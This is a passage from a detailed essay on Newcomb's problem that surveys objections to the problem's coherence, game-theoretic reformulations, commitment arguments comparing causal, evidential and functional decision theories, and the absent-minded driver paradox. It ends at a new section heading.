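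The last step is the weak one because it relies on the assumption that nobody could have foreseen a choice the agent hasn't yet settled. If someone tears a banknote in half and seals the halves in two envelopes, a person holding one envelope knows that the serial numbers match without knowing either number. Similarly, the pupil could know from the coach's record that the coach has probably foreseen her move, before she has worked out what it is. Her deliberation is effective, since it produces the move, and the coach's prediction still probably matches it.

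James Joyce (2018), a prominent defender of CDT, argues that an agent can choose freely even if her choice is accurately predicted. In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) argues that genuine choice is possible even in a deterministic universe. He compares Newcomb's problem to crossing a street. A sensible person crosses only when she judges it safe, so her decision to cross is correlated with a clear road but doesn't cause the road to be clear. Drescher recommends taking one box and Joyce's theory favours two, but both think there is a choice to make. Anyone who thinks determinism rules out freedom will reject Drescher's view, but in a deterministic universe that objection applies to every decision, so it is no special reason to reject Newcomb's problem.

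EDT and CDT also disagree when the predictor is only 60% accurate for each choice, even with Mackie's smaller prize. Many people could guess a friend's choice that accurately, as Neal's feasible versions of the problem assume, and few would say that the friend had lost the power to choose. Objections that depend on the predictor being infallible therefore apply only to an extreme version of the problem.

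### Maitzen and Wilson's regress

In *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, Maitzen and Wilson (2003) attack the problem's description. Their argument would apply regardless of the predictor's accuracy, how it makes predictions, or the amounts of money involved.

They begin with an agent who sees the two boxes but has no belief about whether the contents of the opaque box depend on a forecast. She should take both, because she has no reason to leave $1,000 behind. This isn't Newcomb's problem, so they then add the belief that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take.

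Maitzen and Wilson then ask in what circumstances she will take the boxes. The circumstances must be those of Newcomb's problem, in which she believes that the predictor has predicted how many boxes she will take. But this answer ends with the same words as the original description, so the same question arises again, and every attempt to complete the description makes it longer.

Maitzen and Wilson consider stopping the regress by reading "how many boxes she will take" as just "two". The agent would then believe that the predictor had forecast two-boxing and left the opaque box empty, so she should obviously take both boxes, and Newcomb's problem would be trivial. If the regress doesn't stop, the problem's description is infinitely long and nobody can understand it. They conclude that nobody understands Newcomb's problem or can solve it.

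But "how many boxes she will take" can also refer to whatever the agent does at a particular table at noon. Her beliefs about the forecast are part of that situation, but nobody has to list them to identify it. Similarly, suppose a bookmaker has sealed a note naming the horse he expects to win tomorrow's race. A bettor can believe that the note names a horse without knowing which one, and she can understand "tomorrow's race" without a full description of it, even if the jockeys also know about the note.

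Maitzen and Wilson accept that their reasoning also makes the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma incomprehensible. They say that a rational player cooperates only if she believes her opponent will cooperate, so each player's payoff depends on what the other believes about what the first believes, and so on without end. In a note, they defend the claim about cooperation by saying that it is true if no rational player ever cooperates. But if no rational player ever cooperates, the regress never starts. Defecting gives a higher payoff whichever move the opponent makes, so a rational player defects whatever she believes, and her opponent can predict this without tracing an endless series of beliefs.

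They anticipate the objection that the agent needs only certain conditional probabilities, such as a high probability that the box is full given that she takes one box. They reply that such a probability is undefined if taking one box has probability zero, as they argue it will unless she already accepts the conditional probabilities that make one-boxing attractive. But this shows only that she must accept the predictor's record and give one-boxing some probability at the same time, which she can do.

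### Slezak's comparison with the Liar

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that the problem is defective but thinks Maitzen and Wilson misidentify the defect. They compare the problem to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one standard approach fails to express anything. Slezak replies that the Liar is paradoxical because people understand it. He thinks Newcomb's problem is also intelligible, and contradictory in the same way.

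His argument combines two statements:

1. The agent chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor forecasts.
2. The predictor forecasts whatever the agent chooses.

If the forecast is reliable, the agent chooses the opposite of what she chooses. The Liar sentence has the same structure, since it is true if and only if it is false. Slezak concludes that the predictor only reflects the agent's own decision back to her, so she is in effect playing against herself.

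Statement 2 describes a perfect predictor, but nothing in Newcomb's problem supports statement 1. An agent who knew the forecast would do best to take both boxes whatever it was, which contradicts the forecast only if the predictor expected one-boxing. She isn't trying to defy the forecast, and in Newcomb's problem she doesn't see it anyway. The conditions are consistent if she takes one box and the forecast is "one", or if she takes two and the forecast is "two". Unlike the Liar sentence, which has no consistent truth value, Newcomb's problem therefore has two consistent outcomes even with a perfect predictor.

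Slezak's schema would fit a different game, in which the agent sees the forecast and has resolved to do the opposite. No predictor can be right about her in that game, so describing its predictor as reliable is incoherent.

Burgess's defense of two-boxing relies on the assumption that an earlier brain state causes both the forecast and the choice. Slezak attacks this assumption too. He argues that the only relevant brain state is the one that constitutes the decision, which comes too late to cause the forecast. He thinks a forecast based on an earlier state would leave the agent room to do something else, which a reliable predictor would also have to anticipate. But his own version of the problem gives the predictor an accuracy of 95%, so the agent does do something else in one case in twenty. An earlier state can be good evidence of a later decision without being identical with it.

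Slezak proposes an experiment in which electrodes on the scalp detect the brain activity that precedes a conscious decision by about 400 milliseconds, and a computer fills the opaque box accordingly. He says this would present exactly the same choice problem. If so, the problem's conditions can be met, and the difficulty lies in deciding what to do. *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* (Burgess 2012) aims to restore the problem's legitimacy against objections from Maitzen and Wilson, Slezak, and Priest.

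### The Gaifman–Koons game

Haim Gaifman described a game in 1983, which Robert Koons took up in 1992, that produces a similar dilemma without a predictor. Adam is about to play checkers for $100, under rules that guarantee a winner. His opponent promises him another $1,000 if he behaves irrationally during the game. Losing on purpose seems irrational, so it should earn the bonus and leave Adam with $900 after he pays the $100 stake. But $900 is more than the $100 he would get by winning, so losing on purpose is rational after all and doesn't earn the bonus. Playing to win then seems irrational because it gives up the chance of $900, so it should earn the bonus, but that makes it rational too.

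The game involves no forecast and no hidden influence, and nobody doubts that Adam can move his pieces as he likes. It also avoids Maitzen and Wilson's regress, because its rules don't refer to a prediction of Adam's choice. It therefore seems to show that a dilemma about rational choice can exist without the features that critics of Newcomb's problem find incoherent.

However, the game has its own defect, a contradiction like the Liar paradox. Losing on purpose is rational exactly when it earns the bonus, and it earns the bonus exactly when it isn't rational. The contradiction disappears if "irrationally" means only "badly by the standards of checkers". Adam should then lose, because his opponent is paying him $1,000 to do so.

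Newcomb's predictor responds to what it expects the agent to do, not to whether the choice is rational. Gibbard and Harper said that the predictor rewards predicted irrationality, but that description assumes that two-boxing is rational. The payoffs don't depend on which choice is rational. The Gaifman–Koons game produces a dilemma without a predictor, but only by introducing a circularity that Newcomb's problem doesn't have.

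### Probabilities for one's own choice

Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn raise a different difficulty. They hold that an agent can't assign probabilities to her own options while she is deliberating. In Levi's phrase, "deliberation crowds out prediction". While she treats the choice as hers to make, she can't also forecast it as a spectator would.

One argument for this thesis relies on the connection between probabilities and bets. The odds at which a person would bet on rain indicate how likely she thinks rain is. But suppose she is choosing between tea and coffee, slightly prefers tea, and can stake $5 on a bet that returns $25 if she orders coffee. She may take the bet and order coffee to win it, however unlikely she was to order coffee before, so her willingness to bet doesn't indicate how probable she thought coffee was. Levi and Spohn add that an agent's probabilities for her own choices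 would be useless anyway, because she ranks her options by what they offer and not by how likely she is to take them.

The thesis appears to threaten EDT. On the usual definition,

P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a),

so if the agent has no probability P(a) for her act, the conditional probability in the evidential formula is undefined. But one can take conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by this ratio. Newcomb's story, with conditional accuracy specified, gives the probability of a full box for each act directly. The $900,000 that EDT assigns to one-boxing at 90% accuracy doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to take one box.

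CDT is in a more awkward position. Let p be the agent's probability that she will one-box and q her probability that the opaque box is full. At 90% accuracy,

q = 0.9 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8 × p.

An agent who gives the box a 50% chance of being full must also give a 50% chance to her taking one box. If she can't assign a probability to her own choice, she can't assign one to the box being full either. CDT can still recommend two-boxing here, because its expected payoff is $1,000 higher whatever the chance that the box is full. But in problems where CDT's recommendation depends on that chance, the thesis would leave it with no recommendation.

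Wlodek Rabinowicz examined these arguments in 2002 and concluded that an agent can predict her own choice while deliberating about it. The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure her beliefs about that choice, but it doesn't show that she has no such beliefs. Similarly, a thermometer that warms a drop of water gives a bad reading, but the drop had a temperature before it was measured. Someone considering a job offer may think it very likely that she will decline and still go on weighing the reasons. An agent who was already certain what she would do would have little reason to deliberate, but Newcomb's problem doesn't require that certainty.

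As thiagovscoelho reports, José Luis Bermúdez (2018) relies on the "tickle defence" to argue that the supposed real-life examples aren't Newcomb problems. In the lesion example, suppose the lesion leads people to smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices this desire already has evidence of the lesion, and smoking gives her no more, so EDT and CDT both allow it. Bermúdez adds that nobody can face a conflict between the two theories without knowing her own utilities, because she needs them to calculate either recommendation.

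This objection works well against many medical examples but less well against Newcomb's problem. One-boxers and two-boxers want the same money, so an agent can't tell which group she belongs to just by knowing her utilities. The predictor may have noticed how she tends to reason, and her choice can still be evidence of that tendency.

Richard Jeffrey once thought that Bayesian decision theory might fail on Newcomb's problem, but late in life he decided that the problem wasn't a decision problem. In *Subjective Probability* (2004) he compared such problems to Escher's staircase, on which "an unbroken ascent takes you back where you started". Each step looks sound, but the steps don't fit together. His reason was that in a genuine decision problem, an agent making up her mind becomes more confident that she will choose one option, while the probability of each state *given* each option stays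 the same.

Suppose she starts out 50% sure that she will one-box, facing a predictor that is 90% accurate for each choice, and then becomes 99% sure. If the conditional probabilities stay the same, her probability that the box is full rises from 50% to 89.2%, as if her decision affected its contents. If she instead keeps that probability at 50%, because the contents were settled long ago, then the probability of a full box given one-boxing must fall from 90% to about 50%, which removes the evidence that made one-boxing look attractive.

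Jeffrey's argument, unlike Levi's thesis, gives the agent probabilities for her own options, so the two objections can't simply be combined. The rise to 89.2% also need not mean that she thinks she is influencing the box. In the model with temperaments, she can learn about her temperament from her growing resolve, as a patient learns from a symptom. Unless her inclination has already revealed everything the predictor knew, her choice is still evidence about the box's contents when she acts, and EDT and CDT can still disagree.

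## The claim that ordinary Bayesian game theory already handles predictors

A game theorist analyzing Newcomb's problem will want to know who moves when, what each player can see and what each player wants. The usual story leaves out what the predictor wants. With that added, standard methods give an answer, and supporters of these methods conclude that accurate prediction needs no special theory. The best way to judge this view is to write the games down.

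### A predictor who wants to be right

Suppose the predictor is a player who gets 1 for a correct forecast and 0 for a wrong one. It forecasts first, and then the agent, who cares only about money, chooses without seeing the forecast. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell below.

| | Forecast "one" | Forecast "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000; 1 | $0; 0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000; 0 | $1,000; 1 |

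Two-boxing strictly dominates for the agent. The predictor has no dominant option, because it wants to match her choice. But it knows her payoffs and can work out that she will take both boxes, so it forecasts "two" and leaves the opaque box empty. This is the only Nash equilibrium, even if the players may randomise, since any chance of one-boxing lowers the agent's expected payoff. The predictor is always right, and the agent leaves with $1,000.

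This predictor only has to believe that the agent is rational, so it needs no brain scanner or record of earlier players. Game theorists call the reasoning iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. One-boxing is strictly dominated, and once it is removed, the forecast "one" is strictly dominated too and can also be removed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the fundamental theorem of epistemic game theory as the result that players who are rational, and who commonly believe that they are, choose strategies that survive this procedure. In many games several combinations survive, and the players may not reach a Nash equilibrium, but in this game only two-boxing with the forecast "two" survives.

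The predictor's preference for predicting correctly can be as weak as we like. If it had no such preference, it might fill the box anyway, and the agent would take both boxes and leave with $1,001,000.

### A commitment the predictor can see

If the agent instead moves first, committing herself in full view of the predictor, the predictor's strategy becomes a rule that assigns a forecast to each commitment. There are four such rules, the same four that Fearful's predictor has in Wolpert and Benford's analysis. Only the rule of forecasting the commitment it has seen always earns the predictor its reward. The agent then compares $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both, and commits to one box.

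This game has another Nash equilibrium, in which the predictor forecasts "two" whatever it sees and the agent takes both boxes. Neither player would gain by changing alone. But the equilibrium depends on a threat that the predictor has no reason to carry out. If it saw the agent commit to one box, it would do better to forecast "one". Game theorists exclude such equilibria by requiring subgame perfection, which means that players must act optimally even at points in the tree that they never reach. The equilibrium in which the agent gets $1,000,000 is the only one that meets this requirement.

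The commitment could be an ordinary contract, signed before the forecast, under which the agent forfeits $2,000 if she takes the transparent box. Once she signs, taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 worse off than taking only the opaque box, whatever it contains. One-boxing is now dominant, and the predictor knows this and fills the opaque box. A follower of CDT will sign, because signing causes the predictor to fill the box, and she would pay up to $999,000 for the opportunity.

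Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, considers a stronger kind of commitment, in which an agent turns her future self into an automaton that will take one box. He thinks it uncontroversial that an agent who knows what is coming and can bind herself before the prediction should do so. But when the boxes arrive, she is only carrying out a plan and no longer decides anything. The agent with the contract does decide, but between payoffs that the contract has changed. Neither agent weighs the original payoffs and chooses to leave $1,000 behind.

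Schwarz came to this point through an undergraduate class. Few of the one-boxers accepted EDT. After some discussion, many agreed that their reasoning also supported taking one box when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that committing to one box makes the predictor likely to put in the million. One class is weak evidence, but it suggests that some people who say "one box" are solving the game with a visible commitment.

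### Doubts about who moves last

An agent may also be unsure about the order of moves. Suppose she thinks there is a probability p that the predictor will see her choice and change the contents to match it. Otherwise the original contents stay as they are. If x is the amount she expects the predictor to have put in at the start, her expected payoffs are

one-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × x

two-boxing: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × (x + 1,000).

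The expected gain from one-boxing over two-boxing is p × 1,000,000 − 1,000, whatever x is, so she should take one box if p is above 0.001. Sjölander's policy-maker faced the same threshold because both p and Δ measure a causal effect on the contents of the box.

A predictor that knows p can work out the agent's choice. It fills the box at the start if p is above the threshold and leaves it empty if p is below, and it is always right. Perfect accuracy in equilibrium is therefore compatible with both one-boxing and two-boxing. The agent's choice depends on her beliefs about the order of moves, and she can't learn that order from the predictor's record.

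Agents who enjoy risk are an exception. Suppose an agent's utility is the square of the money she receives, and let p be 0.001. If the box starts out empty, she prefers to take one box, for the small chance that the predictor comes back and puts in $1,000,000. If it starts out full, she prefers to take both, for the very high chance of getting $1,001,000. In either case she prefers the choice the predictor didn't predict, so there is no equilibrium without randomising and the predictor can't be perfectly accurate.

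In Newcomb's story, p is zero because the contents of the boxes are fixed before the choice. Someone who takes one box because she suspects a trick may be sensible, but her reason is the same as in the case of Mackie's hidden trapdoor.

### Committed agents and opportunists

So far the predictor has known the agent's motives, but a Bayesian game can also represent a predictor who has to guess them. Suppose half of all agents are committed one-boxers and half are opportunists, who take whatever pays best. The predictor gets a signal of the agent's type that is correct with probability 0.9 for both types.

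By convention, everyone in a Bayesian game chooses optimally, so the committed agents need payoffs that make one-boxing their best choice. We can suppose they would regret breaking their commitment as much as losing $2,000. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, argues more generally that the description of a game's outcomes must include everything that matters to the players.

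If the reading is "committed", the agent is committed with probability 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, so the predictor forecasts "one". If the reading is "opportunist", it forecasts "two" by the same reasoning. The table gives the expected payoffs in money.

| Agent's type | Probability that the box is full | Taking one box | Taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
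| Opportunist | 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |

Committed agents take one box and expect $900,000, while opportunists take both and expect $101,000. An opportunist who takes one box expects only $100,000, because the prediction is based on her type, which her choice doesn't change.

An agent who could choose her type should therefore choose to be committed, which is worth $799,000. An opportunist already standing before the boxes should take both, which is worth $1,000. One-boxers who ask why two-boxers aren't rich are correctly comparing types (the rows of the table), and two-boxers who appeal to dominance are correctly comparing the choices available to a given type (the columns).

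This is consistent with a standard result, Harold Kuhn's theorem of 1953, which implies that, for players who remember their own moves, a plan is optimal exactly when each step is optimal at the point where the player takes it. The theorem covers only the steps in a player's plan, and an agent's type isn't one of them because she doesn't choose it. If we add an opening move at which she picks her type, the best plan is to become committed and then take one box. Each step is then optimal too, because her payoffs have changed by the time she reaches the boxes.

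Which type is better also depends on how common each one is. The predictor should follow its reading only if committed agents make up between 10% and 90% of the population. If they make up 1%, a reading of "committed" comes from a misread opportunist eleven times as often as from a committed agent. The predictor then does best to forecast "two" for everyone, as Levi's predictor does, which makes it right 99% of the time and leaves the committed agents with nothing.

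The philosopher David Gauthier tried in 1986 to defend something like the committed type as a rational agent. He called the idea constrained maximisation and used it to argue for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Beckmann argues that attempts to spell it out either reduce to orthodox game theory or conflict with its concepts. The committed agent illustrates both problems. If she would regret taking both boxes, she is an ordinary player with unusual preferences. If she wants only money, as the opportunist does, and takes one box anyway, then under standard theory she is making a mistake.

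### What a player holds fixed when considering a change

The answer "take both boxes" comes from an assumption in the definition of equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only her own strategy. When the agent in the game with the hidden forecast considers taking one box, she compares $1,000 with $0, because she assumes that the forecast would still have been "two". She does not consider that a predictor good enough to foresee two-boxing might also have foreseen one-boxing.

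The same assumption appears in models that describe players' beliefs explicitly. In the models that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a player who does a is rational if, for every alternative a′,

Σ P(s) × u(a, s) ≥ Σ P(s) × u(a′, s),

where s runs over the possible moves of the other players. The probabilities P(s) are the same on both sides. In effect this is Lewis's formula for CDT, with the other players' moves in the role of dependency hypotheses.

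Robert Aumann's 1987 model, in "Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality", seems at first to leave more room for a predictor. Each possible state of the world specifies what every player does, including the agent whose decision we are studying. An initial probability distribution over states can therefore link the agent's choice to the forecast as closely as we like. We can use the distribution from the model with temperaments, in which choice and forecast agree 90% of the time.

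An agent in that distribution who takes one box thinks, given her choice, that the box is full with probability 0.9, so she expects $900,000. She is rational by Aumann's test only if she could not expect more by taking both boxes, with the probability still at 0.9. She would expect $901,000, so she fails. An agent who takes both boxes thinks the box is full with probability 0.1. She expects $101,000 and would expect $100,000 by switching, so she passes. EDT compares the $900,000 with the $101,000, which Aumann's test does not do.

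Aumann showed that if the players share an initial distribution, and each passes this test in every state, their behaviour forms a *correlated equilibrium*. This generalises Nash equilibrium to cases in which the players' moves are linked, as a traffic light links the moves of two drivers. One-boxing still has probability zero in every correlated equilibrium of the game with the hidden forecast, because anyone who takes one box would gain $1,000 by switching with the probabilities held fixed. The only correlated equilibrium is again "predict two, take two".

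Game theory alone does not determine whether an agent's beliefs should stay fixed when she considers a different act. Stalnaker, whose work on conditionals led to one version of CDT, wrote in 1996 that decisions in games call for no special concept of rationality. Other people's acts are "just facts about an uncertain world", about which a player has degrees of belief. On this view, the standard of rational choice in a game comes from individual decision theory. An analyst who prefers EDT could put P(s | a) on the left of the inequality and P(s | a′) on the right without changing the players, moves or payoffs, and the agent would then take one box.

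The difference is partly between two kinds of conditional. Suppose a stranger has just left the room, and we didn't see what she was carrying. "If she took one box, she got the million" is probably true, because the predictor is usually right. Suppose we then learn that she took both and found the opaque box empty. According to CDT, "If she had taken one box, she would have got the million" is false, because the box would still have been empty. Logicians call the first kind indicative and the second subjunctive. Beckmann finds that the justification of equilibrium concepts depends on whether the formal framework can distinguish them, and prefers Stalnaker's framework to Aumann's because Stalnaker's represents what players would believe in situations that never arise.

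In most games, holding the other players' behaviour fixed is harmless. If two firms submit sealed bids, neither has any reason to treat a change in its own bid as a sign that the other bid is different. EDT and CDT differ on whether a player facing an accurate predictor should treat a change in her own choice as a sign that the prediction is different. Equilibrium analysis assumes that the prediction stays fixed, so it gives one-boxers no independent reason to change their minds. Some theorists have proposed equilibrium concepts that drop this assumption.

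### Commitment in place of a new theory

Supporters of functional and updateless decision theory often argue that agents who follow these theories end up richer. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, disputes this, although he is very sympathetic to one-boxing in the standard problem. A follower of CDT who expects to meet predictors can commit to one-boxing now, because the commitment will cause those predictors to fill the box. Taking only one box will look like a mistake ex post, but committing to it was the best choice ex ante and was consistent with CDT.

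DiGiovanni treats everyday examples in the same way. Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, had argued that Newcomb-like problems are everywhere because people constantly reveal how they make decisions. In one of his examples, a job candidate's manner shows whether she will be bold. DiGiovanni replies that resolving to be bold gives the candidate a confident manner, which the interviewer then sees. Her resolution therefore causes the good impression, just as the visible commitment caused the box to be full.

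Computer programs can make commitments of this kind precisely. DiGiovanni cites a program that plays the Prisoner's Dilemma by reading its opponent's code, cooperating if the code is identical to its own and defecting otherwise. With the payoffs given earlier, two copies earn 3 each. A player who instead submitted a program that always defects would earn 1, because the other program would defect too. It is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium for both players to submit the cooperative program. A player considering a different program holds the other player's *program* fixed, even though that program's move would change.

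A commenter on DiGiovanni's post, interstice, objected that if followers of CDT do best by committing to act as the newer theories recommend, then there is pressure towards those theories. DiGiovanni answered that such a commitment makes CDT's followers act like followers of the newer theories only in cases where it influences someone's prediction. Suppose an agent commits on Tuesday. If a predictor studies her on Wednesday, the commitment helps her, so CDT favours covering that case. If a predictor studied her on Monday and has already filled the box or left it empty, nothing she does on Tuesday will change the contents. CDT gives her no reason to cover that case, so she will take both boxes, whereas FDT recommends taking one box in both cases.

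Newcomb's problem, as philosophers usually tell it, is the Monday case, because the agent first hears of the game when the boxes are in front of her. DiGiovanni's argument explains how a follower of CDT can do well against Wednesday's predictor, but she still doesn't get the million from Monday's. He accepts this, and denies only that a tendency to one-box without any such causal benefit would generally help an agent gather more resources.

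Another commenter, Chris Leong, thought that if followers of CDT often turned themselves into followers of FDT, one could fairly say that CDT had lost the competition. DiGiovanni compared these agents to consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. A consequentialist who keeps promises because doing so has good results is still a consequentialist. The comparison is reasonable while the agent can still explain her rule by its effects. It fits less well when the rule has no good effects in the case she faces and she follows it anyway because she has made herself unable to do otherwise.

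Schwarz reports that Spohn recommends that an agent bind herself long in advance, in case she ever meets a predictor. Doing so by Sunday would cover Monday's predictor. But whether this benefits her depends on which predictors exist, as Schwarz shows with a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. This game also has two boxes, but the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque one only if it predicts that the agent would take *both* boxes in Newcomb's original problem.

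Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge, including people who would take one in the original. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time about each disposition, the two dispositions compare as follows:

| | Disposed to one-box in the original | Disposed to two-box in the original |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Newcomb's Revenge | $101,000 | $901,000 |

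One-boxers are $799,000 ahead in the original game and $800,000 behind in its reverse. An agent who will meet one of these predictors gains by binding herself to one-box only if the original game is at least slightly more likely than the reverse.

A commenter on Schwarz's page objected that people often reward trustworthiness and that predictors like the one in Newcomb's Revenge are rare. This plausibly describes human life and gives people a good reason to become trustworthy, but it is an empirical claim about which predictors an agent is likely to meet. Another comment adds that real people also care about integrity, reputation and the other person's welfare. If so, many everyday cases that look like Newcomb's problem have different payoffs, and we can explain why people cooperate in them without a predictor.

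### Limits on what rational players can learn

The predictor in the game with the hidden forecast deduces the agent's choice from her payoffs. A predictor who doesn't know her payoffs has to learn from her behavior, and Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, prove that any learning rule can fail to predict what she will do.

Their example is matching pennies, played once a day for a prize such as an ice cream cone, a milk shake or a bag of chips. A wins if the coins match and B wins if they differ. Each player knows their own liking for the prizes but not the other's. Suppose for now that they care only about today's prize. If A predicts that B will show tails, A will show tails for certain. A good predictor in B's position will foresee this and show heads, so A's prediction will be wrong.

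Both players can predict well only if at least one of them randomises, and a rational player randomises only if the two options are exactly equally good. If B thinks A will show heads with probability 0.127, B's options are equally good only if B's utilities for the four prizes satisfy one particular equation. Foster and Young suppose that nature drew these utilities at random from a continuous range, so the probability that they satisfy the equation is zero. Only finitely many histories are possible by any given day, so B can make only finitely many predictions, and the probability that the utilities satisfy the equation for any of them is still zero. On every day, therefore, at least one of the players predicts badly.

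The harder part of the proof extends the result to players who care about the future. The theorem covers two-player games that are nearly zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is roughly the other's loss, and in which every equilibrium of the exactly zero-sum version uses all the options. If the players are rational and each is slightly uncertain about the other's payoffs, then with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play never settles near a Nash equilibrium. A weaker corollary applies to any finite game if the uncertainty about payoffs is normally distributed. Failure then has a positive probability, because large errors can turn any game into something like matching pennies.

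Foster and Young write in their published abstract that predictions are substantially wrong "a positive fraction of the time", a more cautious claim than the "almost every time period" of a manuscript version. The theorem concerns players who meet repeatedly and learn only from each other's moves, whereas Newcomb's agent plays once and her predictor may use a questionnaire or a brain scan.

Newcomb's agent also has different motives from the player in matching pennies who always wants to do the opposite of what the other expects. If she wants only money, two-boxing is her dominant option, so even a mediocre learner would soon expect it. The theorem applies more naturally to the agent with a taste for risk, who prefers one box when the predictor expects two and both when it expects one.

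Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may find stable averages in the behaviour of players who can't predict each other. A predictor could therefore have a good record over a population even where two rational players could not learn to anticipate each other's next move. But the theorem does show that rationality alone doesn't make people predictable to one another in every game.

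### Accuracy in equilibrium and accuracy for each choice

Critics can object that the worked games replace Newcomb's problem with easier ones. The predictor with the hidden forecast is right every time, but only because the agent always takes both boxes. If she took only one box by mistake, once in a thousand games, the forecast would still be "two". This is Levi's predictor again, and EDT also recommends taking both boxes against it.

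The other games also remove the conflict. With a visible commitment, the predictor is right about both choices, but the choice causes the forecast, so CDT and EDT both favour one-boxing. In the game with types, the predictor is right about 90% of one-boxers and 90% of two-boxers, as Neal requires. But an opportunist knows her own type, so for her the box is full with probability 0.1 whatever she does.

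| Game | Right about the agent if she takes one box | Right about her if she takes both | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden forecast | 0 | 1 | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| Visible commitment | 1 | 1 | One box | One box |
| Types, for an opportunist | 0.1 | 0.9 | Both boxes | Both boxes |

The result in the last row holds generally because a player's type in a Bayesian game is her private information, so she knows it. If the predictor's evidence concerns only her type, she can learn nothing more about the forecast from her choice. Bayesian games of this kind therefore have the tickle defence built in.

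The model with temperaments specifies how the prediction works, yet the conflict between EDT and CDT remains. It is therefore a counterexample if a defender replies that specifying how the prediction works solves the problem by removing the conflict. Game theory allows such a model, because a chance move can assign each agent a temperament that the predictor sees and the agent doesn't. John Harsanyi, who introduced types in the 1960s, wanted his models to cover players who lack full information even about their own payoffs.

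The defender has a better reply. In the model with temperaments, 90% of the agents with one temperament take one box although they want only money, which is a mistake by the standard test. If they all corrected it, everyone would take both boxes, the predictor would learn to forecast "two" for everyone, and we would be back in the game with the hidden forecast. When agents want only money and their choices can't affect the forecast, none of them takes one box in any standard equilibrium. The predictor can therefore stay highly accurate for each choice only if some agents have other motives or keep making the mistake.

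This explains why the worked games never quite reproduce Newcomb's problem, but it doesn't show that nobody could face it. Models of players' beliefs, unlike orthodox Bayesian games, allow a player to think that other people choose irrationally. An agent may have good evidence that she comes from a population in which many people take one box and the predictor usually foresees that choice, and she may not know whether she is disposed to take one box or two. Under the standard test, she should still take both boxes, because the test holds the probability of a full box fixed while she compares her options. One-boxers reject this step.

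## The claim that a simulating predictor is just an extra decision point

Suppose the predictor forecasts the agent's choice by simulating her in detail, and fills the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box. If the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person, her choice may determine what the box contains. On this view, the simulation is an earlier occasion on which the same agent faces the same choice, and the predictor isn't a second player.

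The game then has one player, who decides twice and doesn't know on the second occasion that she has decided before. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. For players who remember their own moves, a plan is optimal if and only if each of its steps is optimal, but this equivalence can fail for players who forget them.

### The absent-minded driver

The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A driver sits in a bar, planning his way home along a highway. The first exit leads into a dangerous area, for a payoff of 0. The second leads home, which is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The two exits look the same, and at the second he won't remember passing the first. They form one information set, so his plan has to treat them alike.

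Always exiting pays 0 and always continuing pays 1. If he instead continues with probability p at each intersection, his expected payoff is

4 × p × (1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is largest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a coin toss at each intersection gives him 1.25.

Randomizing helps the driver because he applies the same rule twice on one trip, which puts p² into the formula. Piccione and Rubinstein call a problem absent-minded if two points on a single path through the tree belong to the same information set. Isbell showed in 1957 that without absent-mindedness, some plan that doesn't randomize does at least as well as any plan that does. This is because the expected payoff is then linear in the probabilities at each information set, and a linear function is largest at one end of its range.

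The driver's plan looks wrong to him once he is on the road. Suppose he planned always to continue. When he reaches an intersection, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so his expected payoff is 2 if he exits and 1 if he continues. Yet he has learned nothing, since he knew in the bar that he would reach an intersection.

The same thing happens if he may randomise. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3. He then reaches the second intersection two-thirds as often as the first, so at any intersection he thinks it is the first with probability 0.6. If he could now choose a new probability for this intersection and any later one, he would cut his chance of continuing to 1/3. That raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8 as calculated on the road, but lowers it from 4/3 to 1 as calculated in the bar. The only plan he would never want to revise in this way is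 to exit with probability 5/9, which has an expected payoff of about 1.19 as calculated in the bar.

The conflict disappears if he assumes that he can change only what he does at the present intersection. Exiting now pays 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing pays 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, where 2 is his expected payoff from following his plan at the second intersection. He is indifferent, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a player who makes this assumption never has a reason to depart from an optimal plan, provided the player's beliefs match how often he visits each point.

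Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox and hold that the driver can determine his action only at the intersection where he is. In reply, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, ask why the driver should regard a change of action now as "no evidence about future behavior" when identical circumstances will recur. They consider both readings reasonable and doubt that decision theory offers a way to choose between them.

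This resembles the dispute between CDT and EDT, except that the driver's other decision takes the place of the forecast. Treating the predictor as a second decision point therefore doesn't settle whether an agent who considers changing its choice at one point should expect the same change at the other.

### Newcomb's problem with one player

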